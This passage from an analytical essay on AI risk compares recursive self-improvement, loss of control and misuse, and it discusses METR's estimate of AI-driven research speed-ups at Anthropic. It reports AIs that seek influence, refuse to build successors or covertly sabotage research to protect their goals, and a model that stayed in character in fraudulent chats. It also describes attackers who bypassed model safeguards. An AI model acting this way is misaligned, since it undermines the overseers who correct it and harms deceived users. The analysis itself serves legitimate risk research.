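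Christiano describes two ways people might lose the ability to correct problems. In the slow one, AI systems become extremely good at achieving whatever people can measure. For example, a government wants less crime but can only measure reported crime, and its AI systems find ways to reduce the reports by trial and error. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to repair without more AI, which also pursues something measurable. People may be getting richer throughout, and they may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

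In the sudden version, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. Developers would struggle to weed them out, because doing well in training is also a good way to gain influence. These systems are useful and behave well as long as people could recover from their failure. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack creates a moment when people could not recover, and many automated systems fail together. Military leaders might issue an order and find that nothing happens. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems, and the sudden version depends heavily on that frequency. He also warned that if developers fix every small failure promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to prompt a larger response.

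Recursive self-improvement would make most of this worse. The current AI would help choose the next one's objectives, so it could pass on its faults. A system with a reason to protect itself would get better at doing so. A self-improving system would also need access to computing power, code and training data, which a cautious company would be very reluctant to give. The largest effect would be that faults became harder to reverse, because people would have less time to fix them.

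Russell raises a possibility that makes it harder to set RSI aside completely. Humans would run out of ways to improve AI before a superhuman machine did, so if self-improvement stalls, people may never build superintelligence. This is right if improvement becomes impossible beyond some level. If it only slows, as in the growth model with r below 1, capability keeps rising and people may still build superintelligence later. The hospital example does not require superintelligence in either case.

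### An argument without a date

None of the four steps includes a date. Russell suggested that superintelligence might be about eighty years away, but still wanted work to begin at once because preparing might take a long time.

In a review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, Hanson compared Russell's warning to an abstract warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500. Engineers have usually waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent failures, and future AI might turn out to be the services Drexler described, none of which could affect the whole world. This was a reasonable objection to designing safeguards for unknown machines, but it is weaker now that engineers have working agents to examine.

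Hanson's deeper complaint was about how much Russell was asking for. Russell wanted the field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and instead build ones that are uncertain about what people want. An invented example shows why uncertainty might help. A household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the owner would welcome this, a gain of 10 points for the owner, and a 40 per cent chance that the owner would hate it, a loss of 20.

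| What the robot does | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Throws the box out at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Goes ahead but lets the owner stop it | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone, because the owner knows whether the robot's action would please them and the robot does not. If the robot were certain that the owner would be pleased, leaving the switch alone would gain it nothing. The result also assumes that the owner makes the right choice about whether to switch the robot off. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, lists human irrationality among the unsolved problems, because a machine that watched somebody lose at chess might conclude that the person wanted to lose.

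Christiano estimated the severity of the problem in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. He guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, after accounting for the chance that people succeed. He thought the loss would be close to 100 per cent if they failed as badly as possible.

Still, removing the intelligence explosion from the argument changes which danger could come first. In the older argument, the critical failure of control came after self-improvement had begun. The four steps need only a flawed objective, enough skill and enough access, so control could fail before any RSI. It could also fail in a minor way at first, within one organisation, and people could contain that failure and learn from it.

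### Whether RSI is dangerous only if control fails

The four steps also support the stronger claim that control is the core issue, because RSI would be dangerous only if control failed. If an AI reliably stopped when people told it to, they could also stop it from improving itself. Developers could pause after each round, test the result and return to the previous version if they disliked it. Russell likewise warned that if an explosion began before people could control machines only slightly more intelligent than themselves, it would be too late to gain control. His example of such control was being able to prevent the machines from improving themselves.

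The main worry here is that a misaligned AI doing AI research could corrupt its successors, either deliberately, as Ord feared, or by accident. For example, it might give slightly higher marks to reports that sound confident when it grades the next model's practice answers. That model would learn to sound confident, and could pass on the same bias when it grades the model after that.

Invented figures can illustrate the case for putting control first. If each new generation of AI has a 5 per cent chance of acquiring a serious fault that its makers miss, and all later generations inherit it, the tenth generation has a 40 per cent chance of having such a fault. The risk is the same whether those ten generations take ten years or ten months. Only better control, meaning a lower chance of missing a fault in each generation, would reduce it.

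The reply is that speed affects the chance of missing such a fault. Suppose people usually need six months of using a system to discover it. If a new generation arrives every year, they find the fault before the system has produced a successor. If one arrives every month, six more generations have inherited the fault by then, and the latest may be much better at hiding it. Krakovna made a similar point about institutions, which might fail to keep up even if AI took months or years to pass human level. Christiano called a fast rise in capability a key risk factor, though he was "scared even if we have several years".

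So whether a company can control a system depends partly on how fast the system changes. A company that needs three weeks to correct a fault may have adequate control over a system that it replaces once a year, but with the same methods it could lose control of one that builds a successor every week. RSI leads to loss of control only if control fails, and RSI could itself cause that failure.

Drexler thought that people could have both speed and oversight. Basic research, such as the search for better algorithms and training methods, could run very fast with little human guidance, while people concentrated on supervising the applications, which are outside the research loop. This could work if the research systems produced only components for people to inspect. It is less reassuring if the researcher is itself an agent with access to a company's servers, because the system that needs supervision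 is then part of the research loop.

Misuse is another exception to the claim that everything depends on control. An AI that improves itself and obeys its owner perfectly would make a malicious owner much more dangerous. Drexler acknowledged the risk that his own proposal could empower bad actors. Russell was pessimistic about enforcing safeguards because someone who wanted to take over the world could remove them.

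### Whether an AI would refuse to improve itself

If people would struggle to control an AI's more capable successor, the AI that builds it might too. Gans and Salib both argue that this could give an AI a reason to refuse to build one. Salib notes that words such as "fear" and "want" are shorthand for how a system that pursues goals would act, and need not mean that an AI has feelings.

In Gans's economic model, stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. A paperclip-making AI starts with no power to seize resources. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on specialised AIs with goals of their own, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would use all the resources to gain still more power. The paperclip AI never switches the specialist on because it would end up with no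 paperclips.

This result offers only limited protection against RSI. In the same model, the paperclip AI does switch on research specialists, because it can withhold resources from them. Gans therefore predicts that an AI will hold back from seizing power but not from research, which is what RSI consists of. He also accepts that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself while binding its later self to its original goals.

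Salib avoids these two assumptions and reaches a broader conclusion. In his example, people reward an AI for making paperclips, but it learns to value bending metal into the right shape. The AI then uses the same reward to train a better successor, which discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is more efficient. This is progress by the original measure, but the first AI now has a powerful rival that diverts metal away from bending. The same reward produced a different goal, and the first AI cannot copy its own goal directly because training has spread it across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

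Even exact copies could be a risk to an AI whose goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, because each copy would try to maximise its own output and would compete for the same metal. Faster hardware carries less risk, but to get it the AI might need to build a chip factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing.

Salib then asks in what order an AI would gain three abilities: recognising the danger of a successor, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Most people can follow the argument about danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. If the order of difficulty is the same for AI, it will understand the danger before it can improve itself, and will then hold off on improving itself until it has solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress would level off at around human ability, at least if the choice were left to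 the AIs.

AI systems that would refuse to improve themselves may not be able to prevent the improvement, because developers can order it. Salib accepts that people might push AI past human level themselves. He also warns that people could do this with narrow AI tools, which have no awareness of their own goals and so no reason to refuse. When Conitzer asked an AI to improve a language model it had trained, the AI did so, but that model was far too weak to threaten it.

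Competition could make an AI's refusal to build a more capable successor ineffective, even if nobody orders it to build one. In a forum discussion started by KvmanThinking (2025), *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, one commenter imagined 100 AI agents, 99 of which refuse to build such a successor because it might not share their goals. The remaining agent does not care, so it builds the successor. KvmanThinking replied that any agent with goals would care whether its successor shared them. Another commenter questioned whether real systems would guard their values so consistently, and the commenter who proposed the 100 agents pointed out that an agent asked to speed up a piece of code will normally just try to speed it up.

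If a company tells an AI to build a better model and the AI refuses in order to protect its own goals, the company has lost some control over it. Salib also suggests that a few capable AIs might protect themselves by secretly sabotaging human research with bugs in code, corrupted data and damaged hardware. RSI would then be slower, but only because AI systems were already acting against the people responsible for them. Using this mechanism to argue that RSI is less imminent therefore means accepting that loss of control is more imminent.

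An AI would also lose its reason to refuse once it solved alignment. It could then reliably pass its own goals on to each successor, and if those goals conflicted with what people wanted, so would those of every later system. Salib takes some comfort that people might solve alignment first, since human-level AIs would find it about as hard as people do. But he thinks a superhuman AI built by people would probably solve it before they did.

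KvmanThinking suggested that an AI might need a very deep understanding of its own goals to improve itself without changing them, and that an AI with that much understanding might already be able to take over the world. Loss of control would then come before RSI. But KvmanThinking assumed, without evidence, that taking over the world would be easier than self-improvement that preserves the AI's goals. The suggestion also applies only to AIs that protect their goals, and an AI that builds a better successor whenever somebody asks could start RSI much earlier.

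## 2023 to 2026: the case that misuse comes first

In the four-step argument for a control problem, a system has to go wrong before it hurts anybody. The case for misuse does without even that. It has three steps:

1. AI tools that can help with serious harm are already on sale or free to download.
2. Some people want to do serious harm.
3. Those people don't have to wait for another breakthrough, because the tools only need to work as designed.

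The other two dangers depend on capabilities that AI does not yet have. Full recursive self-improvement requires AI that can do research without people, and strict loss of control requires AI that can permanently escape correction.

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (March 2023), Anderljung and Hazell reported that people were already starting to use AI to automate fraud, violate human rights, make harmful fake images and identify dangerous toxins. They wanted targeted limits on certain capabilities, such as controls on who may use some kinds of model. The three steps are hard to dispute for fraud, but the first is doubtful for an epidemic, because someone with a program that answers questions about viruses would still have much to do before they could release one.

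### Finite attention

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers objected in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (2023), published in the magazine *Noema*. They feared that such warnings would draw regulators and scientists away from mass surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effect of AI on jobs. Not all of these are misuse, but they thought the greatest risk was perhaps that people would use AI to manipulate other people.

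They also argued that extinction would come with plenty of warning. An AI could not do without humans until mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories could run without people. Building such an economy would take a long time, and people could step in at every stage, or "checkpoint". Until then AI would depend on people much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep humans alive.

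That last inference assumes that the AI plans for its own survival. A system with a badly specified goal might do irreversible damage without planning for what comes afterwards. Checkpoints help only if people recognise them and agree to stop. The argument also doesn't cover a person who starts an epidemic with AI's help, or an AI that tricks a person into starting one, because neither would need automated mines. Richards and colleagues accept that AI might manipulate people in this way, and in response they propose working on the manipulation that human scammers already carry out with AI.

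Richards and colleagues also argue about priorities. They compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else, and point out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids. This is a good reply to arguments that rely on infinite losses, but the opposite case can be made without them. A one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely extinction is, and Richards and colleagues say only that it is extremely unlikely.

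They also claim that work on extinction can crowd out work on known harms, but not the other way round. For example, rules against releasing AI models openly might make it harder to inspect the models or to prevent monopolies. They give no evidence that concern about one danger has reduced spending on another. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) similarly thinks that talk of superintelligence misdirects public concern, and counts roughly one episode a year since 2023 in which safety fears have taken over public discussion of AI.

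The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers ranking the dangers a distraction. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he writes that we shouldn't stop working on sepsis just because it kills fewer people than cancer. His argument holds when separate people and budgets deal with each danger, but it doesn't help a small government office that can draft only one AI law this year.

### Slow adoption and fast attackers

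The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued more often than anyone else in this dispute that misuse is the nearest danger. Their 2024 article in WIRED was titled *Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence*. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, published their long essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and to reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

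The essay claims that AI will change the economy slowly, because companies must first build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. This argument does not extend to misuse, because an attacker can skip that slow process of adoption. In a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their argument about misuse depends instead on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability.

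Together, the two arguments make a stronger case that misuse comes first than either does alone. A criminal can start using a new AI tool immediately, while a hospital may need three years to approve, buy and install better defences that use the same AI. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition, and they think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

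They are more hopeful about the longer run. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed humans for years, and anybody can download them. Defenders have gained a great deal from these tools, partly because they have deeper access to the systems they protect. But in the early internet there was a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, so defenders can benefit in the end and still face a few bad years first.

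The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls for urgent work on alignment and governance. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it does not answer the point about attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they announced that they would write less about AI's present effects and more about the medium term. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take RSI seriously enough to make measuring progress towards it the first item on the agenda of STABL, a nonprofit they are starting.

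They do not accept that RSI is close. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended work and its performance on tasks with easily checked answers, which most tests of AI's research ability use. In one of their projects, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. They still expect the pace of change in society to depend more on people and organisations than on AI capabilities.

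The concession strengthens the misuse argument, which no longer depends on the other dangers being far-fetched. Two master's students, Arifette and Dabert, had argued for attending to misuse and bias partly on the grounds that AI could not redesign its own core programming without human input. That argument weakens as AI becomes able to do more of the research, unlike the one that relies on attackers being fast.

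### How much the tool adds

Misuse uplift is the term for what an AI system adds to a person's ability to do harm, beyond other available tools.

Suppose a fraudster can write 100 letters a day by hand, 300 with templates and mailing software, and 900 with a chatbot. The chatbot multiplies output by nine compared with handwriting, but only by three compared with the templates and software. The threefold increase is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to withhold the chatbot, because without it the fraudster would go back to the templates. If an equally good chatbot is already free to download, withholding this one would not reduce the fraudster's output.

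People who report uplift don't all use the same baseline. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on the misuse of its own models, defines uplift as how much more harm people cause with AI than without it, and divides it into speed, scale and depth. That is a reasonable way to measure the effect of AI as a whole, but it will usually give a higher figure than a comparison with the next best model. Kapoor and Narayanan use a demanding baseline for cyberattacks. They point out that language models build on decades of automated tools, which already find flaws at a scale no human could match.

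An incident from July 2026 shows that an attacker can use AI and get little uplift from it. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, reports that the attacks one hacker had the AI run by itself failed, but that the hacker stole data by conventional means. According to the entry, the hacker had chosen DeepSeek's model because other companies' safeguards blocked this kind of work.

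Uplift matters most when it reaches people who have the motive but lack the skill. If, hypothetically, one person in a million wants to cause mass death, the world has about 8,000 such people. If one person in 10,000 has the necessary skill, and skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is less than one. An AI that gave the skill to one person in a hundred would raise that number to about 80 without changing anyone's intentions.

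### A forecast for epidemics

The best estimates of the risk of mass death from biological misuse come from forecasts, because the risk can't be tested by experiment. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, reports forecasts from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how their answers would change if AI reached certain abilities.

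| Situation | Median expert's forecast for the year |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar. A rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If the higher rate lasted for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 14 per cent instead of 3.

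Most participants did not expect AI to pass the virology test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched the top team by April 2025. Taken literally, this result moves the median expert's forecast to 1.5 per cent.

There are reasons not to read it so literally. The test measures advice about experiments, and an amateur with excellent advice may still fail in the laboratory. An expert who learns that AI passed it years earlier than expected might conclude that the test was a poor sign of danger, or that everything else will come early too. "Human-caused" also seems to include laboratory accidents, so some of the baseline may not be misuse. Ten years without such an epidemic would be likely at either rate (97 per cent at the lower, 86 per cent at the higher), so experience will not soon show which is right.

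The drop to 0.4 per cent assumes that companies keep their most capable models private and hard to jailbreak, and that major economies require suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the first protection can last, because models that anybody can download are only months behind the best private ones. Anthropic has also found that rival developers covertly trained their own models on Claude's answers, and its research suggests that such copying can pass on dangerous abilities without the safeguards. If the first protection fails, much more depends on screening, and the 0.4 per cent figure does not show what screening could achieve alone.

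### Espionage and theft with fewer people

Cyberattacks are much better evidence because they have already happened. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation the company had found and stopped. Anthropic's coding agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The targets were about 30 technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

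If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the AI does its share as well as people would and that nothing else holds the staff back. AI may have increased the harm by much less. The attackers breached only a few of their targets, as Qasim reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025), and a state can afford to hire hackers anyway.

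The strongest evidence of 2026 is in Anthropic's September report, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was run by a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Western intelligence agencies link the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group took more than 300,000 identity records from one North African government authority, along with registry data on over half a million companies.

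Others wanted money. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that threatens to publish stolen data unless victims pay, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another affiliate stole credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Across the report's cyber cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

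These cases support the third step of the misuse argument. The attackers used Claude models below Anthropic's most capable classes, so the attacks did not depend on having a better model. Anthropic also says that lone operators sustained campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones in how well they organised the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill.

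It's harder to say how common this misuse is, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and, as Martin notes, gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports, lists 289 attacks in which people used or may have used AI: 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of those in 2025 and 79 of those in 2026. In most of the 289 attacks it only assisted a person, and in 25 it ran on its own.

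Part of that growth must come from security companies looking harder. The site's editors grade only 146 of the 289 as confirmed and warn that they count reports, not attacks. But the change in AI's role is harder to explain as a change in reporting, and other investigators have seen it too. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompting to teams of autonomous agents. Google has a commercial interest in this threat, since a companion post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), promotes its AI defence product.

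### Fraud that looks like ordinary conversation

Anthropic also found a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and told customers that all the profiles belonged to real people, when Claude operated about three in four of them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. The studio would have needed about 350 people, each writing one message a minute for eight hours every day, to write that many. It hired some real people for video calls, which Claude could not make.

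The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the business was a deception. Narayanan and Kapoor had described this difficulty in *AI safety is not a model property*, on their AI as Normal Technology site. A persuasive email is the same text whether it is used for marketing or phishing, so training cannot teach a model to refuse only the phishing. They concluded that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model, where attackers use its output.

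The dating case only partly fits that account. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some with users who were seriously ill or in acute distress, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A better-trained model might have stopped in those conversations, but the studio would still have had the other conversations.

### What the biology cases add

The September report also describes researchers, several with links to state institutions, who bypassed Anthropic's restrictions to use Claude for biology that could serve medicine or weapons. In one month, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts connected with institutions of hostile states. Most were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic's safeguards forced one group working on dangerous viruses to use weaker models, and Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help.

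Anthropic saw a persistent effort by such institutions to obtain the technology, but it did not conclude that Claude is about to make a biological attack possible. That careful reading limits the misuse argument, which has strong evidence for large-scale theft and fraud but still only forecasts of mass death.

But the margin is shrinking. Anthropic had been confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It "cannot make that same assurance" for its current models, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by the Florida radio station WDBO. In response, Anthropic has set stricter limits on biological questions.

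### Larger harms make the order less clear

The argument that misuse comes first weakens as the threshold of harm rises. A fraudster needs a model that writes well. A small group that wanted to kill most of humanity would probably need more planning and persistence than its members could supply, so it would have to hand much of the work to an AI. A system that could do that work could also do enormous damage in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it, and the group would be relying on imperfect control methods to make it obey. At that scale, the same system makes both misuse and loss of control possible, and it is no longer obvious which would happen first.

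Biology may be the exception. A pathogen spreads without further instructions, so a person might need only knowledge from the AI, not a tireless agent. A bounded tool of the kind Drexler described could supply that knowledge without raising much of a control problem. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. If those obstacles hold, the AI would have to help people overcome them, and it would then begin to resemble the capable agents that are difficult to control.

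Even at 100,000 deaths, it is uncertain whether misuse or loss of control would come first. At 1.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one human-caused epidemic of that size is about 7 per cent over five years. Anyone who thinks loss of control has a higher chance than that of killing as many people in the same period should therefore consider it more likely than the epidemic. Including other kinds of misuse, such as attacks on power grids, would raise the total risk from misuse above 7 per cent, but the institute's study doesn't cover them. Surveys in which respondents rank misuse above loss of control don't settle the order either, unless the questions specify the same amount of harm over the same period.

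The harm already under way does not necessarily need the most preparation. Banks lose money to fraud every month, which shows them where their defences are failing and gives them a reason to fix them. An epidemic or a permanent loss of control would not give defenders the same chance to learn from repeated losses. This is a reason to prepare early for misuse as well as loss of control, since some defences against misuse also take years to build.

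### Defences that work against both

Many defences against misuse also help against loss of control, which gives people who put misuse first a good answer to the charge that they neglect loss of control. Richards and colleagues end their essay with the hope that work on probable harms may prevent the improbable one. Kapoor and Narayanan make the argument in more detail. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, because it helps wherever the harm comes from. With Bommasani, they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

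The overlap is real but uneven.

| Defence | Against a person misusing AI | Against AI that nobody controls |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing flaws in hospital and power-grid software | Closes a way in | Closes the same way in |
| Screening orders for synthetic genetic material | Can stop a suspicious buyer | Can stop an order that an AI places or asks somebody to place |
| Checking who may use a powerful model | Keeps out some dangerous users | Does little if the model itself is the danger |
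| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | Works until somebody gets round it | May fail if the model has learned the wrong goal |

The first row describes something that has already happened. In 2026, AI agents broke into some real companies, though nobody had directed them to attack real companies. Repairing a security flaw would have been as useful against those agents as against a thief. The last two rows cover much of what AI companies do about misuse, and these measures help least against AI that acts without human direction.

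Resilience can also help with the slow kind of failure Christiano described, in which people come to depend on systems they can't repair. If the hospital group that let an AI run its waiting lists had kept some staff who could book patients by hand, it could have switched the system off without stopping surgery. Those staff would be equally useful after a criminal attack.

However, the defences in the first two rows protect the world outside the AI company. An AI that helps build its successor already works inside, with access to the code and training data its job requires. If it passed a fault on to the next model, neither defence would catch it, because it would not need to break into a hospital or order anything from a laboratory.

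## 2025 to 2026: how much AI speeds up AI research, and the dates drawn from it

In August 2026, staff from METR, the nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, began work inside Anthropic to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before and, if so, how much of the change came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the new pace at about twice the old one, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Until then, people who considered self-improving AI the nearest danger had relied mainly on theory and on figures that the companies chose to publish. Within a week of the report, one well-known group of forecasters had brought its dates forward by more than a year.

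### An estimate of twice the old pace

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the report. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

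The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, that progress is now "around twice" as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, also draws on evidence it could not publish. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

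The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 applies to one way of analysing the scores. Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as noise in the data. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

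A single large jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month, and one unusually good model adds six more. The index gains 18 points that year instead of 12, then 12 again the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that this happened with Claude Mythos. But METR also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Those scores do not fit that explanation, and adding them raised the estimate by about 0.2.

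AECI covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those that a computer or a language model can grade. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). An earlier acceleration may have been limited in a similar way. The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up at about the time developers began training models to reason at length and using more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Three of Epoch's four measures showed the change. The fourth, from a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, continued in a straight line. Epoch tentatively suggests that developers had not been training models for such restricted conditions. A new training method can thus speed up progress on some benchmarks even if people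 did all the research behind it.

### Whether AI was the cause

METR confidently ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation, that Anthropic had simply begun to increase its training compute faster. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Its 80 per cent figure refers to the acceleration still under way in October 2026. METR calls the figure a guess with substantial uncertainty, and readers cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted it.

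Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Outsiders can therefore argue about the index, but they have to decide how far to trust METR about the cause.

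One reason to trust the result is that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, so they had not set out to confirm it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose models METR's staff often use, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. On the other hand, METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during or before the work and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's contribution. METR also depends on companies for future access. Its staff disagreed about the result, though most people on the project accepted a figure of about two.

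Anthropic's own estimates had been rising. In April 2026 it described AI's contribution as "well short" of doubling its pace of progress. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said AI was speeding up its progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

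The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic has made a doubling one of its formal thresholds. Under its safety policy, the threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated AI research could plausibly explain the increase. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The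 plausible range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say with confidence whether the company has reached 2.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff contributed eight times as much code per person per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. By the third quarter the amount was over 45 times the 2024 level, and Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September, according to a securities filing described by Infobae (October 2026) in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*.

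Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what an eightfold rise in code might mean for research. The effect shrinks at each step:

1. Coding is only part of the job. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on it. If code output rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, a standard economic formula gives a rise in each researcher's output of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.
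2. Research also needs computing power for experiments. Greenblatt suggests weighting labour at 0.55 and computing power at 0.45. With the same chips, research then goes 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast.
3. Better research is only one source of better models, as Cotra points out, because companies also train them with more computing power. If each source had supplied half of past progress, and training compute kept growing as before, the overall pace would rise by a factor of only 1.4.

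The first step assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, programmers working with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Correcting for that would reduce the rise from eightfold to about 4.4-fold. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. After considering such problems, Kwa's central estimate was that coding agents alone had multiplied researchers' output by about 2.5, but others at METR disagreed.

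The 45-fold figure is harder to interpret because the answer Kwa's equations give for it depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other research work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Kwa's answer for an eightfold rise hardly depends on this, but only because of a mathematical coincidence near 8.

| How well extra code substitutes for other research work | Researcher output if code rises 8-fold | Researcher output if code rises 45-fold |
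|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 2.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 2.9 times | 12.2 times |

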